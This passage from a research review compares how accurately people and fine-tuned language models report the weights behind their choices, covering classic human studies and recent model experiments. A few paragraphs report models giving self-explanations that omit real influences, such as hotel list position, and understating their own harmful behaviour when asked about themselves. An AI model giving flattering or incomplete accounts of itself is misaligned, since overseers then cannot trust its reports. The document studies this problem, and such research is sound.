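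Other results are harder to explain away. In a 1972 study by Slovic and two colleagues, stockbrokers and business students rated stocks based on eight attributes. The students' average stated weights correlated 0.79 with their average recovered weights, but the brokers' correlated only 0.34. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate a stock and were still aware of the steps, while the brokers did it automatically. A 1971 field study of job preferences found a similar pattern. Stated weights predicted the evaluations of people with job experience much less well than regression weights did, but predicted those of inexperienced people better.

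If that explanation is right, practice can reduce people's self-knowledge, which would matter for any judge with long training. But the evidence is weak, because the correlations of 0.79 and 0.34 compare group averages, and averaging cancels out individual errors. A group of students could show a high correlation even if each student misjudged their own weights, as long as their errors went in different directions.

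Individual scores from that period varied widely. In a 1973 study, 14 people rated hypothetical university teachers and ranked ten attributes by importance. The rank correlation between each person's ranking and the weights estimated by regression from their ratings averaged 0.55 but ranged from −0.13 to 0.84. John and Edwards suspected that the attributes were correlated and the weights badly estimated, because some weights were negative for qualities that ought to count in a teacher's favour.

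### Recognising a policy, and admitting to it

Reilly and Doherty tested whether students could recognize their own judgment policies, first in 1989 and again in *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992). They had students make a series of judgments, estimated each student's policy by regression, and later asked the students to pick out their own policy from an array that included other people's. The students succeeded far more often than they would have by guessing.

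This result suggests that people know something about their weights that they fail to express when they have to produce the numbers themselves. Choosing from a line-up doesn't require the skill of turning a sense of what matters into points out of 100. But a line-up can be easy if the policies differ in obvious ways. A student who is the only one in the line-up to have ignored a certain attribute can pick out the right policy just by knowing that they ignored it. A correct choice is therefore better evidence of self-knowledge when the other policies are similar to the student's own.

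Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000) found something similar in *Measuring Doctors' Self-Insight into Their Treatment Decisions*, a study of general practitioners whose prescribing decisions researchers had already analysed. The doctors could pick out their own policies from a set, and seemed to recognise them more by which information counted at all than by how much each piece counted. Such a doctor could correctly tell a patient that smoking affected the decision and age did not, but still be unreliable about how much smoking it would take to change the decision.

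People may also know their weights and prefer not to state them. Brookhouse, Guion and Doherty (1986) found that the wish to give a socially desirable answer was one source of the gap between stated and regression weights. A manager who favours good-looking applicants, for example, has a reason to state a weight near zero for appearance. Concealment and ignorance can produce the same gap, so a low score for weight accuracy is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge when some answers are embarrassing. One advantage of studying choices between flats is that few people are embarrassed to say how much they care about kitchen size.

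### Teaching people a rule for pricing diamonds

With natural preferences, nobody knows the true weights, and the researcher has to rely on estimates. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, got round this by teaching people a rule of their own making. The 17 participants were students who saw 100 diamonds on a computer screen, each with scores from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carat. They guessed the price of each diamond, and the computer then showed the right one. In the first experiment, the price was

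200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500

plus some random variation. The students never saw this formula. Afterwards they ranked the four attributes and stated how many times more important each was than the least important one. These are instilled weights, and the method is close to the one that researchers now use with language models.

John and Edwards computed what the diamonds would cost under each student's stated weights and correlated these prices with those given by the true rule. In the first experiment, with nine students, the median correlation was 0.94 for both the rankings and the stated ratios, and 0.97 for weights recovered from the students' own price guesses. Equal weights would have reached 0.76, and pricing by carat alone 0.86. So most of the students could describe the rule almost as well as they could apply it, even though nobody had put it into words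 for them.

Three of the nine made price guesses that showed they had learned the rule, but their stated weights fitted neither the rule nor their own guesses over the last 50 diamonds. All three named cut as the most important attribute, although carat counted twice as much. John and Edwards wondered whether they were repeating a common belief about real diamonds. If so, they reported that belief instead of what they had learned, which is the kind of failure a researcher wants to be able to detect in a model.

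The second experiment, with eight students, varied how the attributes were correlated. For four students, colour and clarity rose and fell together. All four learned the rule, and the median correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00 for every way of asking, including ranking and trade-offs. Those figures somewhat overstate the students' accuracy, because it matters little how someone divides the weight between two attributes that almost always agree. For the other four, good colour usually came with poor clarity, and good cut with low carat. Two of them never learned the rule well, and only one gave valid weights under every method. The experimenters also had the students correct inconsistencies they pointed out between their answers, which may partly explain why the methods agreed so well.

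John and Edwards called their findings strong evidence that people are aware of their own cognitive processes. That is too confident for a study of 17 students and four attributes. They also scored the students' reports against the rule the experimenters taught, so a student who mislearned the rule but described her version of it perfectly would have scored badly. A study of self-knowledge should mainly compare a student's report with the weights recovered from her own guesses.

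### Newer methods

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a technique from market research. In their first study, 272 people imagined buying a house and chose from 14 sets of three homes that differed on six attributes. They then reported the weight they had given each attribute, both by dividing 100 per cent among the attributes and by rating each from 1 to 9. They were instructed to recall the weights they had used, not to judge afresh how important each attribute was. A day or two later, 239 of them repeated the study, and the accuracy scores were reliable.

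Fourteen choices are far too few to estimate one person's weights on their own. The statistical model therefore uses everyone's choices to help estimate each individual's weights, on the assumption that people resemble one another to some extent. Classic studies often asked for a hundred or more judgments, but Cash and Oppenheimer prefer this approach because long tasks tire people and may push them into relying on a single attribute. The drawback is that each person's estimates move towards the group average, so someone who merely reported what most buyers want could seem to know more about herself than she does.

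In their third study, people who described their weights more accurately made choices that pleased them more. An earlier poster, *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2023), reports a similar link for songs. Participants chose among descriptions of songs and then listened to the last three on offer. The larger the gap between a person's stated and recovered weights, the more the chosen song fell short of the one they enjoyed most, with a correlation of 0.20. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation, and carelessness alone could produce it, since a person who rushes through the task will both choose and report badly.

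Morris and colleagues ran the largest set of tests. For each of their first three studies, they recruited 300 people in the United States and kept between 235 and 251 after excluding those who paid too little attention or failed other checks. Each participant made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. Study 1A used one fixed set of pairs of homes to rent. Study 1B used new pairs for each participant, in case the first result depended on the particular homes. Study 2 used real films, described by qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers compared each person's reported weights with the recovered ones.

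| Measure | Study 1A, homes | Study 1B, homes | Study 2, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation between reported and recovered weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, with only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mean absolute error, on a scale from −100 to 100 | 13 | 12 | 21 |
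| Named the correct choice method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the studies of homes chose by a single attribute and could get a correlation of 1 by naming it. Their reports are accurate, but such a policy is easy to describe. Excluding these people lowers the averages by only about 0.05. Participants also knew something about the relative weights of the attributes they used, and did not score well just by knowing which ones they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues left out the attributes to which a person had given almost no weight, the averages were 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51.

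The participants also read descriptions of the three shortcuts (using a single attribute, counting attributes equally, and noting only which option is ahead) and said whether they had used each one. The shortcuts combine into six possible choice methods, so a guess would be right 17 per cent of the time. The participants did two to three times better than that, but in all three studies most of them got the method wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from the researchers' procedure for identifying the shortcuts. It was correct in at least 80 to 90 per cent of cases when tested on simulated choosers, but real people's choices are probably less consistent.

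In Study 4, Morris and colleagues described the first experiment to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44, while the actual correlations were 0.80 in Study 1A and 0.86 in Study 1B. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior academics were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. Yet the group predicted almost exactly how many participants would name the correct choice method, at 36 per cent. The scientists therefore had a mistaken belief about weights in particular rather than a general distrust of self-reports, and the senior academics had probably held that belief longest.

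### Differences between people

Individual accuracy averaged 0.80 but ranged from perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues checked whether the choice method, the fit of the statistical model or a poor understanding of the questions could explain the spread, and together these accounted for at most about a quarter of it. They also tested participants' attention and reasoning, asked about their experience of choosing homes or films, and gave them questionnaires about their insight into themselves. None of these measures, including self-reported insight, predicted accuracy after a correction for the number of comparisons.

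Asking people how well they know themselves doesn't help anyone decide whose self-report to trust. This result should be read with some caution, because each person's accuracy score is a correlation over nine attributes, and a score that noisy will not correlate strongly with anything. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that some of the spread in accuracy may be measurement error and suggest testing the same people twice. The repeat test by Cash and Oppenheimer gives some reason to think that the differences between people are partly real, at least over a day or two.

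The setting probably made accurate reporting easier. A table listed the attributes by name, whereas someone who visits a real flat may never notice that the smell of the stairwell put her off. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it. They gave their reports straight after 100 similar choices, with little at stake and nothing to be ashamed of. Morris and colleagues accept that accuracy may be lower where attributes are less explicit or where people have a motive to hide a bias. Participants also described choices they had already made, so the results don't show that people could have described their weights while choosing.

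### Why the older and newer results differ

Morris and colleagues mainly blame the older studies' assumption that everyone uses a full weighted sum. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979), which dates from the same period as those studies, supports this view. It divided people by how "configural" their stated policies were, meaning how much the weight on one attribute depended on the values of others. A tenant with a configural policy might care about the kitchen only if the flat is big enough to have guests. When people described an essentially linear policy, their stated weights and the regression predicted very similar judgments. When they described a highly configural policy, the predictions differed, and the stated policy explained some of the variation in judgments that the regression had missed. A researcher who treated the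 regression as the truth would therefore have underestimated how well these people knew their own policies.

The allowance for shortcuts is unlikely to fully explain correlations as high as 0.80, since Morris and colleagues say that their results stay much the same under other ways of computing the weights. Squared indices in some early studies made accurate people look inaccurate, as did treating any weight that missed statistical significance as zero. Small samples added to the problem, because a few poorly estimated policies could influence the conclusions of a whole literature.

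The tasks also differed. The stockbrokers were exercising a professional skill, and their stated weights may have described how one ought to value a company rather than how they did it themselves. The tenants in the newer studies only had to say what they liked. I expect people to be better at the second task. A direct test would give the same people both tasks and score them the same way.

The accuracy of people's stated weights also differs between homes and films, even when the same researchers use the same method. It averaged at least 0.80 for homes but only 0.57 for films, so no single correlation can serve as the human benchmark. A score of 0.6 would probably put a model below most people on homes, but it would be about average on films.

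## Asking models for their weights and comparing them with people

John and Edwards taught students a rule for pricing diamonds without stating it, and then asked them how much each attribute mattered. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on a language model, but teach it a hundred rules instead of one and question it in a context window that contains none of its choices. The results have led to the claim that models, with some training, describe their own decision weights about as accurately as people do.

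### From broad tendencies to numbers

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues published the forerunner of this work, an experiment in which models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the fine-tuning examples never explicitly mentioned this tendency, and the context window contained no hint of it.

This self-report was coarse. A model that can only call itself risk-seeking or cautious will be right half the time by guessing, and the label "risk-seeking" doesn't specify how large a prize would make up for a given risk. Plunkett and colleagues adapted the method to ask for five numbers for each of a hundred kinds of choice, which are much harder to guess.

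### Weights taught by example

They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The experiment then had three steps.

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 5,000 example choices, 50 for each character. Each example showed two options and named the one that scored higher under the character's weights. The weights themselves never appeared.
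2. They had each model make 50 new choices for each character, every one in its own context window, and recovered the weights by logistic regression.
3. They showed the model two more options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute "while making your decision", on a scale from −100 to 100. They did this ten times for each character, in separate windows, and averaged the answers.

In the third step, Plunkett and colleagues asked the model about a decision that the prompt forbade it to report. They wanted the model to process the options as it would when choosing, without leaving a choice in the context window from which it could infer its weights.

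The table gives the correlations from the November 2025 revision of their paper. The last three rows come from two further experiments, in which they also trained the models to report.

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered weights with the weights they had tried to instil | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with recovered weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original model before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
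| Reported with recovered weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported with native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reported with native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models learned to choose as the characters would, and could then describe with moderate accuracy what they had learned. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the recovered weights. The original models, which had never seen the examples, gave reports almost unrelated to those weights, so the fine-tuned models were not just saying what most condo buyers want.

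Errors in the recovered weights can explain only some of the shortfall. For GPT-4o, those weights correlated at 0.84 with the instilled ones, so the highest correlation the errors allow must be at least about 0.84. Correcting for them could therefore raise the correlation of 0.54 to roughly 0.64 at most (0.54 / 0.84).

### Training on the report

In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on correct answers to the report question for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to about 0.75 in both models.

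The "correct" answers were the instilled weights, meaning those used to generate the examples. These differed somewhat from the weights recovered from the models' choices. Plunkett and colleagues suspected that the differences followed common sense, such as the expectation that a larger condo is better. Training on the recovered weights might therefore have succeeded only by teaching the models to report such leanings. Training on the instilled weights avoids that problem, but it rewards a model for reporting those weights even where its own choices depart from them. A model that reported the instilled weights perfectly would have scored 0.84 or 0.87 against the recovered ones, so a score of 0.75 doesn't show which set the models were reporting.

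The third experiment used 100 new characters with new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Nobody had taught the models any weights for these choices, so the researchers recovered native weights from 100 choices per character. Training on reports about the original characters also made reports about the new ones more accurate, by 0.25 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspected. They call the second round of fine-tuning "introspection training" because the prompt asks for introspection. Fine-tuning on choices may, as a side effect, have disposed the models to state the right weights without introspecting. Atkinson and colleagues, who later replicated the basic result in other models, set out to test this possibility.

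### Naming the attribute that mattered most

Users are more likely to ask a chatbot for its main reason than for five numbers, and Freedman and Toni asked for the main reason in the study described earlier. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, for eight settings in all. The model chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all four. It answered in a single line, such as "A. Safety.", which gave its choice and the attribute it said had mattered most.

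The regression correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. Weighting the attributes equally would have predicted 69.2 per cent, so the models did give some attributes more weight than others. But the attribute a model named contributed most in the regression only 61.0 per cent of the time.

Naming one of the four attributes at random would match the regression 25 per cent of the time. A model that names any advantage of the option it has just picked will do much better, because the other option is often level or ahead on some attributes. If the low, medium and high ratings were about equally common, naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would match the regression roughly half the time. The regression also mispredicts about 20 per cent of choices, and in those cases it credits an attribute that favours the rejected option. The realistic range therefore runs from about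 50 to 80 per cent, and the models' 61 per cent is in the lower half.

Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes mattered almost equally. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by how far the top attribute's contribution exceeded the next one's, and this time scored the models against the attribute that best supported their actual choice. The models named a different attribute 42 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, and 11 per cent of the time in the quarter with the largest. If a tenant cares almost equally about quiet and daylight, it hardly matters which she names. But 11 per cent is still a fair number of mistakes when the choice has one clear reason.

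When an irrelevant attribute replaced a real one, the models' answer was packaging symmetry in 0.3 per cent of cases and the thickness of the label's border in 0.2 per cent. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since anyone can guess that a label's border is not the main reason to choose a drug.

They also asked the same models, in a fresh context window, to score how decisive each difference was for the stated goal, such as the patient's outcome after five years. This prompt called the model an evaluator and didn't mention its choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the regression 61.3 per cent of the time. Asking the model about its own choice was therefore no more informative than asking it to assess the problem.

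Removal tests suggest that the regression was usually right when it disagreed with the model. In 314 cases where the two pointed to different attributes, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time and asked the model to choose again. Its choice changed in 59.2 per cent of cases when they removed the attribute the regression had identified, and in 36.0 per cent when they removed the one the model had named. The 36.0 per cent figure overstates the importance of the named attribute, because in their wider set of tests, two answers to the same problem differed about 27 per cent of the time merely because of a new order or a new random sample.

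Reasoning made the named attribute more accurate in three of the four families. The table averages their results over drugs, policies and software.

| Model | Choices predicted, without → with reasoning | Named attribute matched, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% → 86% | 70% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% → 80% | 48% → 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% → 82% | 60% → 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% → 65% | 56% → 44% |

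Ministral is a poor test of reasoning because its results with and without reasoning come from separately trained versions of the model. The reasoning version's choices were also much harder to predict, which lowers the highest score its explanations could reach. In a single training run of Qwen3-32B, Atkinson and colleagues saw a benefit from reasoning similar to that in the other three model families. With reasoning switched on, the model's reports stayed fairly accurate at the early stages of training, where their accuracy otherwise collapsed.

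Reasoning before answering can bring a model's stated reasons closer to its choices without giving it better access to its own workings. A model that first writes "safety matters most here" can base both its choice and its stated reason on that sentence.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* audits hotel recommendations from twelve mostly older models, comparing the reasons they gave with the attributes that affected their choices. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. The models were more likely to recommend the hotel at the top of the list, an advantage worth about $12 a night on average, but didn't mention this in their explanations. They also cited the brand more often than its tiny effect justified. A sensible traveller might well mention a brand but wouldn't give list position as a reason, so the explanations seem to reflect common sense about how to choose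 a hotel more than how the models chose.

### The strongest models

These models are small or old by the standards of October 2026. A brief search that month found no study comparing reported with recovered decision weights in the year's strongest models, though one may exist. Newer evidence about other kinds of self-report is not encouraging.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than the smaller models'. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*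 (2026) compares models' descriptions of their own traits with people's ratings. Across nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two agreed only on how wordy the models were.

Neither study measured decision weights. Knowing how often one gives in to pressure is different from knowing that noise affects one's choices more than size does, and reports about giving in to pressure are more open to self-flattery. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated their harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. Model size may help more with reporting weights. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all the layers of their Qwen3 models, only the largest model reported its instilled weights accurately. But a smaller one gave fairly accurate reports when they trained only its earlier layers. We can't assume that a stronger model describes its preferences better without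 testing it.

### Have models caught up with people?

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with the people studied by Morris and colleagues. They give about 0.80 as the highest correlation found in people, and suggest that models can report their weights with similar accuracy. The human figure needs correcting, because one study by Morris and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 for homes, though another found only 0.57 for films. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the human and model figures are different statistics.

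Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results. Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters. Pooling weights this way can lower a score. Suppose two tenants both have recovered weights of 80, 40 and 20. One reports exactly those numbers and the other reports 40, 20 and 10. Each tenant's own correlation is 1, so the average is 1, but the pooled correlation for all six weights is only 0.82 because the second tenant halved every weight. Pooling can also raise a score. If one character likes every attribute and another dislikes them all, reports that capture only this difference will have a high pooled correlation.

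Morris and colleagues also fitted a regression to everyone's weights together, and its standardised slopes are the nearest human equivalent to the pooled figures.

| Measure | People, homes | People, films | Models before report training | Models after report training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate correlations | 0.80 and 0.86 | 0.57 | Not given | Not given |
| Everyone's weights together | 0.65 and 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.54 and 0.50 | 0.74 and 0.75 |
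| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.44 and 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 and 0.50 | 0.74 and 0.75 |

By this measure, the trained models did at least as well as people, and even the untrained ones did about as well as people who weighed several attributes. The comparison is rough because the human regression adjusts for what people have in common, such as a general liking for quiet, and random weights have nothing in common to adjust for. This adjustment probably lowers the human figure.

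When separate correlations are averaged, the model that Atkinson and colleagues trained scored 0.83 without any training on reports, about the same as people choosing homes. But they chose its training settings from 15 random trials partly because those settings gave accurate reports, whereas the average for people was not limited to the most self-aware.

The two experiments differ in other ways too.

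| Difference | People (Morris and colleagues) | Models (Plunkett and colleagues) | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in each choice | Nine | Five | Models |
| Form of the preference | Often a single attribute, for homes | Random weights on all five | People |
| Source of the preference | Their own | Taught through 50 examples, in the main test | People |
| Choices they can look back on | 100, just made | None in the context window | People |
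| Choices used to recover the weights | 100 | 50 for instilled weights, 100 for native | People, for instilled weights |
| Number of reports | One set | Average of ten | Models |
| Training on the report | None | Correct answers for 50 or 100 characters | Models |

Most of the differences favour people, but some matter more than others. The number of attributes probably matters less than it seems, because a person has one set of nine weights to describe, while the model has a hundred sets of five. Averaging ten reports gives a modest advantage. If a single report had a reliability of 0.8, the average of ten would have a reliability of about 0.98, and the expected correlation would rise by about a tenth.

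Looking back on one's choices could matter a great deal. Someone who has just turned down 30 noisy homes can remember doing so and conclude that she dislikes noise. The models were fine-tuned on example choices for each character but could not look back at them in this way, and they had no such examples for their native preferences.

The models' largest measured advantage over people is training in reporting their weights, which added between 0.20 and 0.30 to their scores. Morris and colleagues gave people no comparable training, such as showing them 50 correct descriptions of other people's weights before asking for their own. Such training would surely have helped some participants use the scale better.

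It is therefore fair to say that trained models score as well as people, although the pooled figures make this claim look stronger than Plunkett and colleagues' own comparison does. But that doesn't yet show that the models know themselves as well as people do, because the models were coached and the people were not. The models' uncoached scores for native preferences, 0.46 and 0.40, come from the test closest to what the people did, and they are lower than every human figure for the full samples.

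### A like-for-like test

A fairer experiment would give people and models the same pairs of homes, with nine attributes and the range of each one stated. Both would make 100 choices and answer the same report question once. The researchers would allow for the same shortcuts when recovering everyone's weights, and score each chooser separately as well as together. They would also have to vary three conditions:

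- **The source of the weights.** Everyone reports on their own preferences in one part. In another, people and models learn a fictional tenant's random weights from the same example choices, much as the students learned to price diamonds.
- **Memory.** The model reports once with its 100 choices in the context window and once in a fresh window. Some people report at once and others a week later, when they have forgotten most of the pairs. The match is imperfect, because a person can't be made to forget on demand.
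- **Practice.** Half of each group first studies accurate reports about other kinds of choice, such as cars or holidays, and the other half does not.

The confidence interval that Morris and colleagues report for people choosing homes implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31. If models vary as much, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take roughly 150 choosers on each side in every condition. Running one model 150 times on the same homes would mostly repeat the same answer. The researchers could instead teach it 150 sets of weights, or test its native preferences on 150 kinds of choice and recruit a different person for each.

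The most informative test would compare untrained models reporting their native preferences in a fresh context window with untrained people reporting theirs a week after choosing. If the models reported as accurately as the people, neither training nor recent memory of the choices could explain it.

### Better access or better guessing?

Each character's weights were random, so the correct answers for 50 characters contained no information about the other 50. The training in the second experiment must therefore have helped the models use information already stored in their parameters from the example choices, rather than make better guesses about what people usually want.

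The training may have helped simply by teaching the model to include minus signs. People often describe how much something matters without saying in which direction, so a model that has learned from their writing may leave the signs out. Fifty sets of correct answers contain many negative numbers and could correct this. The correlation would then rise even though the model had no more access to its weights than before. Researchers could check by scoring the signs and sizes of the weights separately before and after the training. If only the signs improve, the model has mainly learned how to use the scale.

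Better guessing is a more serious possibility for native weights. A model probably judges which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer from ordinary assumptions about cereal and poverty, so a report based on the same assumptions would often be right. Learning to put such a guess on the right scale, with a minus sign for price, could account for some of the rise from 0.46 to 0.71. One control would be to train another copy of the model to give weights in the same format for people whose preferences the prompt describes in words. That would teach it the scale without asking it to report on its own choices. If its reports of native weights improved just as much, there would be little reason to think the original training had improved access.

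Even if a model really does get better at retrieving its weights, it could be monitoring the choice or looking up stored self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues say the experiment has strong controls against inference from the input, but these controls don't distinguish between the two explanations. Neither do more accurate answers after training, since practice could improve both monitoring and lookup.

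Training a model to report its preferences can also change them. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before. The improvement did not extend broadly to other behaviours. Similarly, training a model to say that Macbeth gives noise a weight of −80 might also make it avoid noisy condos on his behalf. Plunkett and colleagues describe recovering the weights only before the report training. To find out how well a trained model knows its present preferences, a researcher would have to recover the weights again after that training and score the new reports against the new choices.

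## Ruling out guesses from common knowledge and from observed behaviour

A report can be accurate because the decider knows something about itself, or because anyone would have guessed the answer. One example is the tenant whose reported weights correlated at 0.93 with her recovered ones. A stranger who had seen none of her choices could write down what most people want from a flat.

| Attribute | Recovered weight | Tenant's report | Stranger's guess |
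|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Daylight | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Height of floor | −20 | 10 | 20 |
| Quiet | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Kitchen | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Correlation with recovered weights | | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Mean absolute error | | 18 | 18 |

The stranger has a higher correlation than the tenant and the same average error, so the tenant's correlation of 0.93 is no evidence that she has special access to her preferences. She may have introspected imperfectly, or she may have answered from the same general knowledge as the stranger.

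Her report is more informative where it departs from common opinion. Compared with the stranger's guess, her actual weights are 20 points higher for size, 10 higher for quiet, 10 lower for daylight, 10 lower for the kitchen and 40 lower for high floors. Her report departs from the guess in the right direction for size and floors, in the wrong direction for quiet and the kitchen, and not at all for daylight. The correlation between the actual and reported departures is only 0.43, which means very little with five attributes. It may also be inflated, because subtracting the stranger's guess from both lists adds any errors in the guess to both and makes them look more alike. The average weights of many tenants would be a safer baseline.

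An observer control compares the decider's self-reports with reports from someone or something that has only outside evidence about the decider. That evidence may be common knowledge, as it was for the stranger, or it may include the decider's behaviour.

### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson relied on this kind of comparison in 1977. They first collected cases in which people explained their behaviour wrongly. In one, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many shoppers chose the far-right pair as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked directly. In another case, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their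 mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson used an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows to find out where such explanations come from. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job and judged her intelligence, likeability and other qualities. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, including whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The students then said how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Other people, who had not read the file, estimated how much such facts would influence someone. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were right about judgments of intelligence and mostly wrong about the rest. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by consulting shared theories about what usually causes them, and that these explanations are right when the theories are right.

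Agreement between the tenant and the stranger is only weak evidence that she is repeating common opinion. If someone burns her hand, she and an onlooker will both say that it hurts, though only she can feel it. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because we would not expect two people with separate sources of information to make the same errors. The tenant and the stranger both wrongly say that she likes high floors, which is a better reason to suspect her of repeating common opinion than their similar overall scores.

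Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had asked people about differences they had no chance to notice. Each student read only one version of the file, but the experimenters measured the coffee's influence by comparing students who had read different versions. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson's theory could not fail, because they could attribute any accurate report to a correct guess from common knowledge. They thought it more useful to ask when people have access to their own processes than whether they do. An observer control partly answers the objection that the theory could not fail, because it would count against the theory if deciders' reports were clearly more accurate than those of well-informed observers.

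Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report the information they attend to during a task, either while working on it or shortly afterwards. If they are asked later, or about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. On this account, many of the failures of self-report come from the timing and wording of the question.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, reinterpreted the stocking experiment. Shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right and switched to the latest one if it seemed at least as good as the best so far. This habit favours the last pair even though its position is not a reason for choosing it, so the shoppers were arguably right to deny that position was a reason. A fair test would have been to ask them about the comparisons they made.

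Choices between flats listed in a table avoid most of these problems. The tenant sees noise levels vary across a hundred pairs of flats, then immediately answers questions about the same attributes that the researcher put into the regression.

### Observers who saw the choices

In Studies 3A and 3B, Morris and colleagues gave observers much more information by showing each of them the choices of one person who had already chosen between homes or films. The observer then reported the weights and shortcuts the decider seemed to have used. Observers earned a bonus in proportion to their accuracy, while deciders had received none, so any difference in motivation should have helped the observers.

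| Measure | Study 3A, homes | Study 3B, films |
|---|---|---|
| Observers analysed | 212 | 209 |
| Deciders' mean correlation with recovered weights | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Observers' mean correlation (by subtraction) | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Difference | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Variance explained by deciders' reports, relative to observers' | 2 times | 5 times |

The last row looks more dramatic than the others partly because explained variance grows with the square of a correlation. Deciders were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than observers to name the correct choice method. However, on one measure of how well the named method fitted, their advantage for films could have been due to chance.

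This is the best evidence so far that people know something about their weights beyond common opinion. It also shows how accurate their descriptions could be without that knowledge. An observer with no access to the decider's mind reached a correlation of 0.63 for homes, higher than the deciders reached for films. People's descriptions of their own taste in homes had a correlation of 0.80, but much of that accuracy does not require looking inward.

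The observers were people, who can't run a regression in their heads on 100 choices between options with nine attributes each. The researchers obtained the recovered weights by running that regression, so a computer given the same choices could reproduce them exactly. The experiment therefore shows that deciders know more than a motivated person can work out from their choices, but not that they know anything a computer couldn't work out from the same choices.

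Deciders may also have had ordinary private knowledge about themselves. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone from Manhattan who infers that they must be unusually willing to give up space for location. Such a person could be more accurate than an observer from elsewhere without any introspection. If such inferences explained the deciders' advantage, observers from similar backgrounds should have been more accurate, since they would share more of the theories behind them. But demographic similarity explained only 1 per cent of the variation in observers' accuracy, and the data were on average more than five times as probable if similarity made no difference as if it did.

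That check counts against theories that people share with others of their background. It does not rule out individual theories, such as "I'm someone who would hate a small home", or memories of flats the person has turned down. It is also a fairly weak test of the shared theories. If people of the same background differ greatly in how they weigh kitchens against traffic, a similar background would help an observer very little, even if deciders did rely on shared theories. Morris and colleagues add that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although experience should have given them more memories and better theories. A stronger control would use the decider's partner or an old friend as the observer, preferably one who has gone flat-hunting with them.

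Morris and colleagues suggest that a better future experiment would change how people choose in a way they could not predict, for example with subtle visual cues. If people could report the change, neither their memories nor their theories about themselves would explain that ability.

### Another model as the observer

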